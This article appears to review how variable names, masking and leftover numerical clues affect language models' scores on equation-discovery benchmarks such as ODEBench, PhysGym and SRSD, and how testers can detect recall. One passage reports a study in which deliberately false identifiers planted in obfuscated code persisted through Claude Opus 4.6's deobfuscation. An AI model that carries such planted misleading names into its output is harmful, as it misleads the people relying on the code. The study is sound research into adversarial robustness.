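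Meaningful but wrong names affect a model's predictions. In the prediction experiments by Ma and colleagues, again with five example rows, the correct names raised the median R² by 0.343 compared with no names. Shuffling the names within a dataset reduced that gain to 0.046, and names from an unrelated field lowered the median R² by 0.063 compared with no names.

A second experiment shows that wrong names can strongly affect a prediction, although these averages suggest they do little harm. Ma and colleagues built tasks from physical formulas and gave two inputs the same value in every example, so the data could not show which input played which role. The models' predictions followed the names, and swapping the two names reversed the predicted relation. For example, in a simplified Coulomb's law with one charge q and a distance r, q/r² and r/q² fit the data equally well if q equals r in every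 row, so a preference for the first can only come from the names. As Ma and colleagues added examples that contradicted the names, the predictions moved towards the data.

*PhysGym* (2025), a test in which models run simulated physics experiments, also describes a case where variable names strongly influenced the model's hypotheses.

### Misleading names as a test

Wrong names pull the model towards a particular wrong answer, so a tester can use them to see whether it follows the names or the data. If the tester swaps the labels of the first charge and the distance in the Coulomb table, the correct answer becomes r·q2/(4π·ε·q1²). In the first two rows, the force doubles when the column labelled r doubles, so a model that returns the textbook formula has ignored the data.

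*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026), a study of computer code, shows why such results need careful interpretation. Guzmán Lorenzo took a JavaScript program that arranges a network on screen by simulating forces between its nodes. He gave its quantities false names, such as "attraction" for a repulsive force and "amplification" for damping, and then obfuscated the code, making it hard to read. When he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to restore readable code, the false names remained in all eight baseline runs. Yet in 15 of the 17 runs he checked for this, the model's comments correctly described the operation beside the wrong name.

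Guzmán Lorenzo tried four versions of the request, from a plain one to one saying that the names might be adversarial and that the model should check them against the algorithm. The false names persisted in all 12 runs. When he asked for a fresh implementation instead, "attraction" appeared in only one run out of five and "amplification" in none. Even "combustion", an implausible name for repulsion, persisted. But when he replaced all the names with a consistent set of engineering terms, the model corrected them in all five runs.

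The study is small. It used two programs (the other finds paths on a map), and 183 of the 192 runs used the same model. One person designed the tests and scored the comments, knowing which names were false. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected the false names whenever the code was readable. An equation-discovery prompt is readable too, so false names may have less influence there.

Even so, the results imply that a false name in the output is poor evidence that the model misunderstood the problem. In equation discovery it is no evidence, because the prompt usually requires the model to use the names it was given. The tester should map the names back and then judge only the structure of the formula. The tester also cannot rely on a warning in the prompt to cancel the effect of false names.

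A lower score with misleading names is also ambiguous, because the model may have lost the cue that triggered recall or the false names may have misled it. Running the same problems with neutral symbols helps to separate the two explanations. If the model succeeds with x0 and x1 but fails with swapped names, the false names caused the failure.

### Masking as a default setting

Some methods now mask every prompt. *LLM-ODE* (Ziaei Bideh and Gryak, 2026) uses language models to search for the equations of systems that change over time, such as pendulums and animal populations. To discourage recall, its prompts leave out the description of the system, the variable names and the physical units.

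Their example prompt calls the inputs x_0, x_1 and x_2 and lists the permitted operations. It also lists eight earlier formulas from worst to best, and the model must propose three better ones, with a placeholder for every constant. Like an *LLM-SR* prompt, it contains no measurements. It doesn't identify the output as a rate of change, so it avoids the leak from derivative labels. The model has to work from the ranking of the earlier formulas and its general sense of what equations look like.

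Abhyankar and colleagues applied the same policy to every language-model method in their comparison, so that none could gain an advantage from the names.

Ziaei Bideh and Gryak acknowledge that with the names and descriptions, the models could draw on scientific knowledge and might reach accurate equations in fewer rounds. They suggest supplying this information when the method is applied to new systems. Nobody has published the equations of such a system, so the models have no formula to recall, and masking would only remove useful knowledge.

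## What happens to scores when names are removed

Scores usually fall when a tester hides the names, but by widely varying amounts. One language model went from 17 solved systems to 2 after masking. In another test, three models each solved 4 to 9 fewer of the 97 problems after renaming alone, and renaming made practically no difference to a program that discards irrelevant data columns. Most of this variation comes from what else the tester removed and how much the solver could learn from the data.

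### A near-total collapse

Abhyankar and colleagues measured the fall from 17 to 2 with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025. They used ODEBench, a benchmark of 63 systems that change over time, such as pendulums, epidemics and chemical reactions. Many of the systems come from Steven Strogatz's textbook on nonlinear dynamics. The model had to find an equation for the rate of change of each variable. In each of 100 iterations, it received the best equation so far and that equation's NMSE, then proposed new candidates.

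With the original names, the model recovered 17 of the 63 systems exactly (27%), and the error became extremely small within a few iterations. With masked prompts it recovered 2 (3%), and the error levelled off at about 10⁻⁴.

Abhyankar and colleagues ran each system only once, but luck is very unlikely to explain a gap this large. If masking made no difference, a system that the model solved in only one condition would be equally likely to have been solved in either. Even in the least favourable case, where none of the 2 systems is among the 17, a split at least as lopsided as 17 to 2 would occur less than once in a thousand tries.

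In this paper, NMSE is the squared error divided by the squared true values, so an NMSE of 10⁻⁴ is a good fit, with a typical error of about 1%. The masked model was therefore finding equations that predicted well but had the wrong form. This also happened often when the names were kept, where the error was near zero but the equations for 46 of the 63 systems were wrong.

Along with the variable names, the masking removed the titles of the systems and all terms from the field. Take the entry for the Lotka–Volterra model of prey (x0) and predators (x1):

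ẋ0 = x0(1.84 − 1.45·x1)
ẋ1 = −x1(3 − 1.62·x0)

A model given the title "Lotka–Volterra" can write down both equations with unknown constants, whatever the variables are called. Other titles in the set include "Gompertz law", "Van der Pol" and "SEIR model". The drop of 15 systems came from masking the whole prompt, so the test doesn't show how much of it the variable names caused.

(A title can also mislead. The entry called "Duffing" contains the term 0.886·x1(1 − x0²), which belongs to the Van der Pol oscillator. The textbook Duffing equation has a cubic term, x0³, and plain damping. A model that trusted this title would get the system wrong.)

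It also matters whether the prompt included any measurements. Abhyankar and colleagues mention the previous equation and its error, but don't state whether the prompt included data rows. If it didn't, the model given masked names had very little information. Suppose it proposes ẋ0 = a·x0 − b·x1 for the prey and receives an NMSE of 0.2 (an invented figure). From that number it could infer that the equation is wrong, but not that the equation needs a product of x0 and x1. With one such number per attempt and 100 iterations, scores would be likely to collapse even for a model that is excellent at inferring laws from data, because the prompt would contain no data.

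The measurements may also have been too limited to determine the equation. Abhyankar and colleagues illustrate this problem with the equation ẋ = x + 0.1x³. The cubic term adds 90% to the rate of change at x = 3 but only 0.1% at x = 0.1, so data from small values of x look like a straight line, and several standard programs returned roughly linear equations.

Their main experiments suggest that this happens often on ODEBench. PySR, given 200 points from a single run of each system, fully recovered only 2 of the 63 systems. Their method, LLM-ACES, also worked on masked data and recovered 38 with GPT-4o-mini, but it could request new runs from other starting points. So the masked systems are often solvable, but perhaps not from one run. When several equations fit the data, a title or a name can supply the missing information.

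Qwen3-32B recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations, which Abhyankar and colleagues also take as a sign of recall. But they ran these problems only with the names left in, so we can't tell from this result how much the names contribute.

### What the model adds once the names are gone

Another experiment in the same paper tests whether a language model is still useful after masking. In LLM-ACES, the model chooses which mathematical functions, such as sine or exponential, PySR may use, but doesn't write the equations. Abhyankar and colleagues replaced the model with a bandit, a simple program that tracks how well each function has worked, favours the successful ones and occasionally tries one it has used less. The number of systems recovered, out of 30 masked systems, fell from 26 to 23.

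They attribute the difference to the language model's "semantic priors". Masking removes names, titles and descriptions, so these priors can only be general expectations about what equations look like, plus whatever the model infers from the best and worst equations so far, which are included in its prompt.

The difference of three in 30 is also small given that each system was run only once. When Abhyankar and colleagues changed only how the method set aside data for checking its candidates, the total on all 63 systems ranged from 37 to 43, a proportionally similar difference.

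A further comparison, on 15 of the harder systems, used a fixed list of functions (polynomials, sine, cosine, exponential and logarithm) in place of the language model. The median error was about 10⁻¹⁸, against 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ with the language model, and both are zero for practical purposes. On masked data, then, much simpler tools did nearly as well as the language model. But the model's task was only to choose functions from a short list, and a model that writes whole equations may contribute more.

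### Removing one layer at a time

*PhysGym* separates the layers that the ODEBench test removed together. It has 97 physics problems, mostly in mechanics and electricity, with about five inputs each on average. The model picks the input values itself, and a simulator returns the output. It can run up to 100 such experiments before settling on a formula. A problem counts as solved if the formula is equivalent to the true one.

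Each problem comes in four versions:

1. **Level 1** has the full problem text, a description of each variable and its usual name.
2. **Level 2** replaces the problem text with "Unknown context."
3. **Level 3** also replaces the descriptions with meaningless ones, but keeps names such as m and q.
4. **Level 4** also changes the names to var_1, var_2 and so on.

The table gives the success rates, with the number of solved problems in brackets.

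| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0% (64) | 49.5% (48) | 36.1% (35) | 30.9% (30) |
| o4-mini | 62.9% (61) | 41.2% (40) | 32.0% (31) | 27.8% (27) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22.7% (22) | 20.6% (20) | 21.6% (21) | 12.4% (12) |

The last step, from level 3 to level 4, is the renaming itself. After it, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 5 fewer problems, o4-mini 4 fewer and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9 fewer. Removing the problem text and the descriptions had already lowered the count by 29 for Gemini and 30 for o4-mini, but by only 1 for Claude.

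These models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of what today's models would score. The relative size of the steps is more informative.

The first step is large because it deletes the problem text, from which the model can often derive the answer at level 1 without running any experiments. One problem describes a mirror moving at close to the speed of light, states how much light energy hits it and asks for its final speed. The formula follows from the conservation of energy and momentum. Without the text, the model has to discover the equation from experiments. That would be harder even for a model that had never memorised a formula, so the size of the first step has little to do with names.

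Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows the opposite pattern, with almost all of its loss in the last step. It was also the only one of the three not run as a reasoning model, and its limit was 5,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 for the others. This may explain the pattern, because a model that can't work through a long problem text at length gets little use from it, but can still get an immediate hint from a letter such as m or q. However, such different settings make the comparison between models weak.

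The totals also combine gains and losses. *PhysGym* lists four problems with successes at every level except 3, and three with successes only at levels 1 and 4, so removing the names turned a failure into a success in these seven cases. Gemini's net loss of 5 between levels 3 and 4 could, as a hypothetical example, come from losing 12 problems and gaining 7. If names had no effect, a split at least that uneven would still occur more than a third of the time. Claude's loss of 9 is harder to attribute to chance.

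### Why the order of removal matters

When the prompt describes a variable, its name is nearly redundant, but without the description, a name such as m is the only hint that the quantity is a mass. The measured effect of removing names therefore depends on what else is in the prompt.

*PhysGym* removed the names last. Gemini solved 48 problems with both names and descriptions, 35 with names only and 30 with neither. The fourth combination, descriptions with generic names, is missing from the experiment. Suppose Gemini would have solved 46 problems that way (again an invented figure). The same 18 lost problems then divide up very differently:

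| Order of removal | Cost of removing names | Cost of removing descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions first, as in *PhysGym* | 5 | 13 |
| Names first | 2 | 16 |

The first row measures how much names help when nothing else identifies the variables, and the second measures how much they help alongside full descriptions, so neither is the single true effect of removing the names.

Keeping or removing each of the three layers gives eight possible prompts, and *PhysGym* tested four. Running all eight would show the effect of names under every combination of the other two layers, and averaging that effect over the six possible orders of removal would give a single figure. A tester who plans to rename variables but keep the descriptions needs a comparison that *PhysGym* did not run. The effect there is probably smaller than the difference of 4 to 9 problems in the last step.

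### Experiments can make up for missing names

The two stronger models ran more experiments as the prompt became less informative. The averages below cover only the problems that each model solved.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.6 | 12.9 | 15.5 | 20.6 |
| o4-mini | 7.2 | 12.6 | 13.9 | 20.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.5 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 10.9 |

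Gemini and o4-mini increased their number of experiments most when the names were removed, which was also the step where their number of solved problems fell least. They apparently replaced part of the lost information with measurements. The increase may be larger than the table shows, because the problems they still solved at level 4 were probably the easier ones. Claude didn't run more experiments at level 4, and it had the largest drop in solved problems.

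Removing the names made little difference on problems with four to six inputs, but success fell substantially on those with seven to nine. With ten or more, Gemini and o4-mini succeeded only at level 1. More experiments help less as the number of inputs grows. With few inputs, a model can vary each one separately and see its effect, but with eight or nine there are too many combinations to explore without some idea of which inputs belong together.

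Knowledge of the quantities also affects which experiments a model chooses. In the mirror problem, no model succeeded below level 1. At level 2, a Gemini model chose modest energies, and the mirror's speed never appeared to change. The formula contains the ratio 2E/(mc²), where E is the light's energy, m the mirror's mass and c the speed of light. With 1,000 joules and a one-kilogram mirror, this ratio is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. To see any effect, the model would have had to try energies near 10¹⁷ joules per kilogram, which the simulator allows but nobody would pick without a reason.

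When a model is given a ready-made table, it doesn't have to choose ranges in which the law is visible, because whoever generated the data has already done so. *PhysGym* points out that this choice already contains prior knowledge. Renaming may therefore lower scores more in interactive tests than in tests on fixed tables.

### When names appear to do harm

Two of the case studies in *PhysGym* describe problems on which models did better with less information. Both need a closer look.

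One asks for the charge density σ on a plane at distance r from the centre:

σ = 2·ε₀·E₀·a / √(a² − r²)

Here ε₀ is the permittivity of empty space, E₀ is the field strength near the centre, and *a* is a fixed length. At level 3, with names but no descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini and the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro all failed. At level 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the formula after 14 experiments, and Flash found it after 26 once it was allowed to continue. *PhysGym* suggests that the names biased the models at level 3, because nearly all their answers had the form ε₀·E₀ times some function of r/a.

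But the true formula has that form too. Dividing top and bottom by a gives

σ = 2·ε₀·E₀ / √(1 − (r/a)²)

so the names had pointed to the right family of formulas, and the models failed to find the right member of it. A more likely culprit is the choice of values. At level 2, Flash set ε₀ to its tiny real value, and names alone could prompt the same choice at level 3. The outputs would then be so small that almost any formula had a tiny mean squared error. That could explain why two of the wrong answers had errors below 10⁻¹⁷ and looked like excellent fits. With var_1 in place of ε₀, a model has no reason to pick such an awkward number.

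The other problem concerns a charged ball in a rotating tube. Flash and o4-mini solved it only at levels 3 and 4, which *PhysGym* presents as evidence that the context and descriptions did harm. The true rotation speed is

ω = 4·√(13/23) · √(kqQ/(mL³)) ≈ 3.00724 · √(kqQ/(mL³))

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 3·√(kqQ/(mL³)) at level 1 and 3.0072·√(|kqQ|/(mL³)) at level 2. Both have the right form, and the second constant is correct to five digits. They fail because the test requires the exact constant, but both would pass under symbolic accuracy. In this case, the extra information reduced only the precision of the constant.

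### When the data already contain the answer

In *Learned variable-support priors accelerate symbolic regression of physical laws*, He and Chen ran a test that changed only the names. Their program prepares a table for PySR and is not a language model. It combines a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees, with a small neural network that has learned which quantities occur together in physical laws. He and Chen added 20 columns of random numbers to the data for 118 Feynman problems, and the program had to discard these and keep the real variables.

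With 100 rows of data, it discarded 98.4% of the irrelevant columns when the variables had their physical names and 98.3% when they were called x0, x1 and so on. It kept nearly all the real variables in both cases. Even with 20 rows or heavy noise, the names never changed the discard rate by more than 0.3 percentage points. The names don't help here because you can tell from the numbers whether a column affects the output.

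A second part of the program was more sensitive to names. It predicts which functions the formula will need, so that PySR can leave out the rest. It kept 73.8% of the functions in the true formulas when the variables had physical names and 66.7% when they had generic names. At a more permissive setting, the gap grew to 17 points. He and Chen explain that a table only weakly indicates which functions are involved, so the program depends mainly on its knowledge of physics. For example, a hundred rows can clearly show that the output depends on some angle without showing whether the formula contains a sine or another function with a similar curve.

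This sensitivity had little effect on the final results. On 80 Feynman equations, PySR recovered 54% by itself, 66% with irrelevant columns removed, and 68% when the program also restricted the functions. Restricting the functions is the step that uses names, and it adds at most two points, so removing the names can't lower the score much.

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Programmatic Context Augmentation for LLM-based Symbolic Regression*, show how much a language model's score on masked variables depends on how the data is presented. They fully masked one equation, a rearranged electrodynamics formula with four inputs, and had DeepSeek-V3.1 search for it for 100 steps in the LLM-SR loop. The prompt contained either no data, 12 rows of data, or the same 12 rows plus summary statistics. The model did poorly in the first two conditions, but with the statistics the NMSE fell to about 10⁻¹³.

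The most useful statistics were four R² values, one for each input, which measure how much of the variation in log y a straight line in the logarithm of that input explains:

| Input | R² between log y and log of the input |
|---|---|
| x0 | 0.595 |
| x1 | 0.133 |
| x2 | 0.133 |
| x3 | 0.134 |

The inputs vary independently, so these values can be added. They sum to 0.995, compared with 0.657 without logarithms. A weighted sum of the four logarithms therefore explains almost all the variation in log y, which means y is a product of powers of the inputs. DeepSeek proposed this form, y = x0ᵃ·x1ᵇ·x2ᶜ·x3ᵈ, and left the exponents to the optimiser.

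The 12 rows alone contained the same information. In the first row, the inputs are −32.193, 4.357, 4.774 and 1.672, and the output is 2.588. Multiplying the first input by the fourth, dividing by the other two and changing the sign gives 2.588, and the same calculation works for the other rows. The prompt asked for brief reasoning, and the model didn't do the arithmetic. An agent that can run code, like those that Huang and colleagues tested, could compute such statistics itself.

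The case study masked the variable names in every condition, so it can't show how the names would have affected the score. It does show that a low score on masked variables can result from poor data analysis that a few lines of code would fix. But it covers only one equation, and adding similar statistics made results worse on 16 synthetic problems that kept the variable descriptions. DeepSeek's average error (NMSE) on those problems rose from 0.071 to 0.288. When Liu and colleagues let the model write its own analysis code instead, the average fell to 0.036.

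### Why the effects differ

| Test | What the tester removed | What the solver could learn from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abhyankar and colleagues, Qwen3-32B | titles, names and field-specific terms | an error score per attempt, possibly data rows | 17 → 2 of 63 systems |
| *PhysGym*, levels 3 to 4 | names only, with descriptions already gone | up to 100 experiments of its choice | 35 → 30, 31 → 27 and 21 → 12 of 97 problems |
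| He and Chen, choosing columns | names only | 100 rows | 98.4% → 98.3% of irrelevant columns discarded |
| He and Chen, choosing functions | names only | 100 rows | 73.8% → 66.7% of needed functions kept |

The largest drop occurred where the tester removed the most and the solver may have had the least data. Those two conditions came together in the ODEBench test, so it can't separate them. A repeat with the titles removed but the variable names left in, and with data rows definitely in the prompt, would show how much of the collapse remains. (In Yao and colleagues' masked runs, the model at least received numerical features of the data.)

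The effect of removing names depends on the task, because names help only with questions that the data leave open. A solver can usually tell from the data whether a column is relevant. It is harder to tell which function connects the column to the output, and this may be impossible with few rows or a narrow range of values. Coulomb's law with well-spread, noise-free data is an easy case, so a solver that analyses the numbers properly should lose little or nothing from renaming.

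A more capable model's score can fall further when names are removed. In *PhysGym*, Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than Flash at levels 1 and 2, but about as well at levels 3 and 4. Pro's score fell further because it was better at using the text but no better at working from measurements. It may have been better at deriving formulas from a problem description, so the larger drop alone doesn't show that it had memorised more.

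Scores also vary by chance. When Liu and colleagues repeated LLM-SR runs with identical settings but different random seeds, the NMSE on chemistry problems with the small model Qwen3-8B ranged from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹. The *PhysGym* scores are all whole numbers of problems out of 97, which suggests one attempt per problem and level. Chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 17 to 2, but it could explain a fall from 31 to 27, and several runs per problem would be needed to rule it out.

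## Clues that remain after renaming

Renaming variables changes the words in a prompt but not the measurements. Abhyankar and colleagues point out that their masked prompts preserve the numerical structure of the data. A model needs that structure to discover the equation, but it can also reveal a famous law. A model that never sees the word "charge" may still recognise Coulomb's law from the numbers.

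### Inferring a law or recognising it

Take three rows of the masked Coulomb table:

| x0 | x1 | x2 | x3 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.477 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.955 |

Doubling x3 cuts y to a quarter, and doubling x0 doubles y. One model might conclude that y is proportional to x0/x3², then look for rows in which x1 and x2 change and work out their exponents in the same way. Another might see an inverse-square law, recall Coulomb's law, and notice that a y value of 0.477 is 2 × 3/(4π). Both would submit x0·x1/(4π·x2·x3²) and get full marks.

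These three rows don't determine the law, because x1 and x2 never change. The formula could contain x1² with a smaller coefficient, or leave out x2 altogether. A model that submits the complete law after seeing only these rows must have relied on what it already knew. With a full table of well-spread rows, the model can work out the whole law from the data, so its answer no longer shows whether it did that or recalled the law.

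The model can use these clues only if it sees the numbers. An LLM-SR prompt contains no data rows, so the model learns little more than the number of inputs and which earlier formulas fitted best. An agent that can run code has access to every clue in the table.

### Number of inputs, exponents and symmetry

A few simple facts about a formula's shape can be enough to identify it. Of the 100 Feynman equations, 27 have four inputs. Eleven of those are plain products of powers, while the rest contain other elements such as sums, sines or exponentials. Coulomb's law is the only one of the eleven with the exponents 1, 1, −1 and −2. A model that has learned the benchmark's equations could therefore identify Coulomb's law from its number of inputs, its form and its exponents, without the variable names.

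All three can be read from the data. Udrescu and Tegmark built tests for such properties into their solver. To check whether a function of two inputs is a product of two separate parts, the solver picks a fixed value for each input, c₁ and c₂, and compares

f(x₁, x₂) with f(x₁, c₂) · f(c₁, x₂) / f(c₁, c₂)

If the two agree everywhere, the function splits. In the table above, the inputs x0 and x3 pass at the one point where we can try it. The rule predicts 0.955 × 0.119 / 0.477 = 0.239 for x0 = 4 and x3 = 2, which is the true value. (Real tables rarely contain the exact rows needed, so the solver first trains a small neural network to estimate the missing outputs.)

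The solver also checks whether two inputs affect the output only through their sum, difference, product or ratio. In Coulomb's law, the two charges affect the force only through their product, so swapping them leaves the force unchanged. To a physicist, two interchangeable inputs and an inverse square suggest a force between two similar objects, such as charges or masses.

Some laws have the same formula once their variables are renamed. The ideal gas law (nkT/V), the force in a stretched bar (YAΔl/l) and the angular velocity of a charged particle in a magnetic field (qvB/p) all have the form a·b·c/d. In the Feynman benchmark, every input in all three runs from 1 to 5, so nobody could tell from the data which law is meant. Matsubara, Chiba and colleagues (2024) report in *Rethinking Symbolic Regression Datasets and Benchmarks for Scientific Discovery* that about a quarter of the benchmark's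 problems have at least one such duplicate. This doesn't prevent recall, because a model that recalls the wrong law still writes the right formula.

Extra columns can hide the number of inputs. Matsubara and colleagues made a version of each problem with one to three additional columns of random numbers. These columns no longer hide the number of inputs once the solver discards them. He and Chen's program discarded them almost perfectly, but all eight equation-discovery programs that Matsubara and colleagues tested sometimes used them in their formulas.

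### Factors such as 4π

Once a solver has the exponents, the coefficient is another clue. For Coulomb's law it is 0.0796, or 1/(4π). Udrescu and Tegmark note that the only numbers in their equations are simple fractions, e and π, so a model that uses this fact has few possibilities to try.

The factor 4π also hints at the physics. The area of a sphere is 4πr², so 4π next to an inverse square suggests something that spreads out evenly from a point. The same combination appears in the benchmark's formula for the electric field of a point charge, q/(4πεr²). Rearranging a law doesn't remove the factor. For example, solving Coulomb's law for the distance gives r = √(q₁q₂/(4πεF)).

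A correct coefficient is weak evidence that the model recognised the law, because the optimiser arrives at 0.0796 either way. A model that writes 1/(4π) before any fitting is more likely to have recognised it.

### Value ranges and physical constants

The Feynman benchmark treats physical constants such as the speed of light c and the gravitational constant G as ordinary inputs. Udrescu and Tegmark drew most inputs, including constants, at random from 1 to 5, so the column for G looks like any other. This hides the constants well but makes the data unrealistic.

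Matsubara and colleagues rebuilt all 120 problems to test whether programs could discover laws from data closer to real measurements. In their set, called SRSD (symbolic regression for scientific discovery), the constants have their real values and the other inputs have ranges meant to resemble those of typical experiments.

| Law | Input | Feynman benchmark | SRSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coulomb's law, q₁q₂/(4πεr²) | q₁, q₂, r | 1 to 5 | 0.1 to 10 |
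| | ε | 1 to 5 | constant, 8.854 × 10⁻¹² |
| Potential energy, mgz | m, z | 1 to 5 | 0.01 to 1 |
| | g | 1 to 5 | constant, 9.807 |
| Relativistic mass, m₀/√(1 − v²/c²) | m₀ | 1 to 5 | 0.1 to 10 |
| | v | 1 to 2 | 10⁵ to 10⁸ |
| | c | 3 to 10 | constant, 2.998 × 10⁸ |

Real constants can act as fingerprints. In the SRSD version of Coulomb's law, the permittivity is no longer an input, so it merges with the 4π into a single coefficient:

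1/(4π × 8.854 × 10⁻¹²) ≈ 8.99 × 10⁹

A model that fits x0·x1/x2² to the data and gets a coefficient of 8.99 × 10⁹, which physics books list as Coulomb's constant, can probably infer that x0 is a charge. SRSD also allows negative charges, so the sign of the force is another clue, which rules out gravity.

Potential energy is an even simpler case. In the Feynman benchmark, its formula, mgz, is a product of three inputs that each range from 1 to 5. The formula for a diffusion coefficient, μkT, has the same form and ranges, so the two are indistinguishable after renaming. SRSD replaces g and k with their physical values. This turns mgz into 9.807·x0·x1, and most people who took physics at school would recognise the 9.8. It turns μkT into 1.381 × 10⁻²³·x0·x1, with Boltzmann's constant in front.

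(The SRSD ranges aren't always as realistic as the constants. Two charges of one coulomb each, a metre apart, would repel each other with a force of nine billion newtons.)

A language model that recognizes a formula can also recall a term that has little effect on the data. SRSD samples the speeds in the relativistic mass formula evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁵ to 10⁸ metres per second. About two thirds of the rows have speeds below 10⁷, where the mass differs from the rest mass m₀ by less than 0.06%. Even at the top speed, the difference is about 6%. A program with no built-in physics might return y = x0, where x0 is the renamed m₀. A language model could identify the column with values up to 10⁸ as speeds, recall the relativistic formula and add the square root.

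The original ranges also contain clues. Udrescu and Tegmark adjusted some ranges to avoid dividing by zero or taking the square root of a negative number. In the relativistic mass formula, v must stay below c, so v runs from 1 to 2 and c from 3 to 10. At least nine of the benchmark's equations use this pair of ranges, and all nine contain the ratio v/c. A model that has learned this pattern could guess from two columns that the problem involves relativity or light. When a model chooses its own input values, as at level 4 of *PhysGym*, this clue mostly disappears.

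A tester can change a constant's value so that it doesn't give away the law. In *Deep symbolic regression for physics guided by units constraints*, Tenachi, Ibata and Diakogiannis (2023) used Newton's law of gravitation in two sets of tests. They set G to an arbitrary 1.184 in one and to 6.674 in the other, which keeps the digits of the real constant and drops only the power of ten. With 6.674, their program, Φ-SO, found the law with a free constant in place of G. It couldn't have recognised the digits, because its neural network starts untrained on every problem. A language model might well recognise 6.674 in front of x0·x1/x2², but the value 1.184 would give it no clue.

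Constants can also disguise each other. Another of their test laws gives the terminal velocity of a falling object:

v = √(2mg/(ρAC_d))

Here ρ is the density of the air or other medium, A is the object's area and C_d is its drag coefficient. With g = 9.807 and C_d = 0.470, the constants under the root combine to give 2 × 9.807/0.470, or about 41.7, which isn't a familiar constant.

It is unclear whether language models use such clues. Matsubara and colleagues left services like ChatGPT out of their comparison because the SRSD problems are popular physics laws and nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on. That precaution was reasonable, but it means their results don't show whether the models use these clues.

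### Formulas published in generic notation

A model may also have memorised the renamed formula itself. Equation-discovery researchers often write the Feynman equations in generic symbols, because their programs don't use the names. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues, 2024) lists them this way in an appendix table, where problem I.12.2 is x0·x1/(4π·x2·x3²). A tester who renames Coulomb's law and keeps the inputs in textbook order gets the same formula. The appendix also lists equations for predators and prey, gliders and magnets in this notation.

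Papers like this one are public, so they could easily be in a model's training data. A model could then answer a renamed problem correctly without linking it to electricity.

A language model that had memorized the table of Feynman equations would still need a clue to which entry to use. The table lists each formula with a label, such as "I.12.2", so a prompt that keeps the label makes recall easy. A request for "a formula for y from x0, x1, x2 and x3" fits all 27 of the Feynman equations with four inputs, so direct recall is much less likely.

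Even then, a model could use the table as a shortlist, because testing 27 known formulas against the data is far quicker than searching every possible formula with four inputs. The model would be using both memory and data, but its final answer would look the same as one inferred from the data alone.

Shuffling the inputs prevents an exact match with a formula in the table. If the inputs to Coulomb's law are ordered as distance, first charge, permittivity and second charge, the correct answer becomes x1·x3/(4π·x2·x0²), which isn't there. The shortlist would still help a model that tries each formula with the inputs in different orders.

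### Checking whether a model recognises the problem

Testers can look for recognition in at least five ways. A literature search found no study that used any of them on masked equation-discovery prompts, though one may exist. The closest work is the audit in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, in which a model could still identify well-known test networks under obfuscated names. What follows is therefore mostly about how to interpret the results of such tests.

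The first check is data-blind prompting with the masked prompt. Huang and colleagues left the variable specifications in place, but a tester can give the model nothing except x0, x1, x2 and x3. If the model returns Coulomb's law, something in the text must be giving it away, such as a leftover label or the order of the inputs. (For very simple formulas, a match means little. A model asked for a formula with two inputs may well guess x0·x1, which is correct for friction.)

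If the model can't identify the equation from the text alone, the text probably doesn't give it away. But this result doesn't rule out clues in the numbers, because the model hasn't seen any. To test the ranges, the tester can add them to the prompt and ask again. Yao and colleagues included input ranges in their masked prompts, so this check would suit a set-up like theirs.

A more direct approach is to show the model some masked data and ask which law they come from. This should happen in a separate conversation, because the question could prompt the model to look for a familiar law. A correct answer would be better evidence that the model recognised the pattern if it saw only the three rows at the start of this section, since it can't work out the whole formula from those. With a full table, it could work out the formula first and then name the law.

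Naming the law correctly doesn't prove that the model recognised it during the test itself. If the data fit the ideal gas law and the equations for the stretched bar and the charged particle equally well, a model that names the wrong one has still recognised the formula, so the tester should accept any law with the same form. If the model can't name any suitable law, recognition is unlikely to explain its score, although it may have memorised the generic formula without the name.

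Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the tester can search it for words such as "charge", "Coulomb" or "inverse-square law". If the model mentions Coulomb after two rows and then only checks the fit, it recognised the law. If it works out all four exponents and only then remarks that the result looks like Coulomb's law, the recognition came too late to help. "Inverse-square" alone isn't enough to show recognition, because it also describes the pattern in the data.

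The formulas a model tries can also indicate whether it has recognised the law. In the masked test by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.1 left all the exponents open, which it would have had no reason to do if it had recognised the law.

If a model's written reasoning contains no physical terms, recognition is less likely but still possible, because that reasoning may not include everything that influenced the answer.

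Shuffling the order of the inputs is the cleanest of the five checks because it doesn't make the problem harder. The tester runs the same problem several times with the inputs in textbook order and several times in random orders. If the score is clearly lower in random orders, the model was relying on the position of the inputs. Wrong answers may be even more revealing. If the distance is in the first column and the model still answers x0·x1/(4π·x2·x3²), it is reproducing the textbook order even though the data contradict it. If the score stays the same, the order wasn't helping, but the model may still recognise the law from the exponents or the constants.

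The last check is to rescale the inputs, which changes the constants. If the tester multiplies every distance by 1.7, the coefficient in Coulomb's law rises by a factor of 1.7², from 0.0796 to 0.230, and is no longer recognisable as 1/(4π). The factor shouldn't be a power of ten, because a change such as metres to centimetres only moves the decimal point and leaves the digits of a constant like 8.99 × 10⁹ intact. Rescaling doesn't change the exponents, so a model can still recognise the inverse square. A stable score therefore shows only that the model didn't depend on the particular constant.

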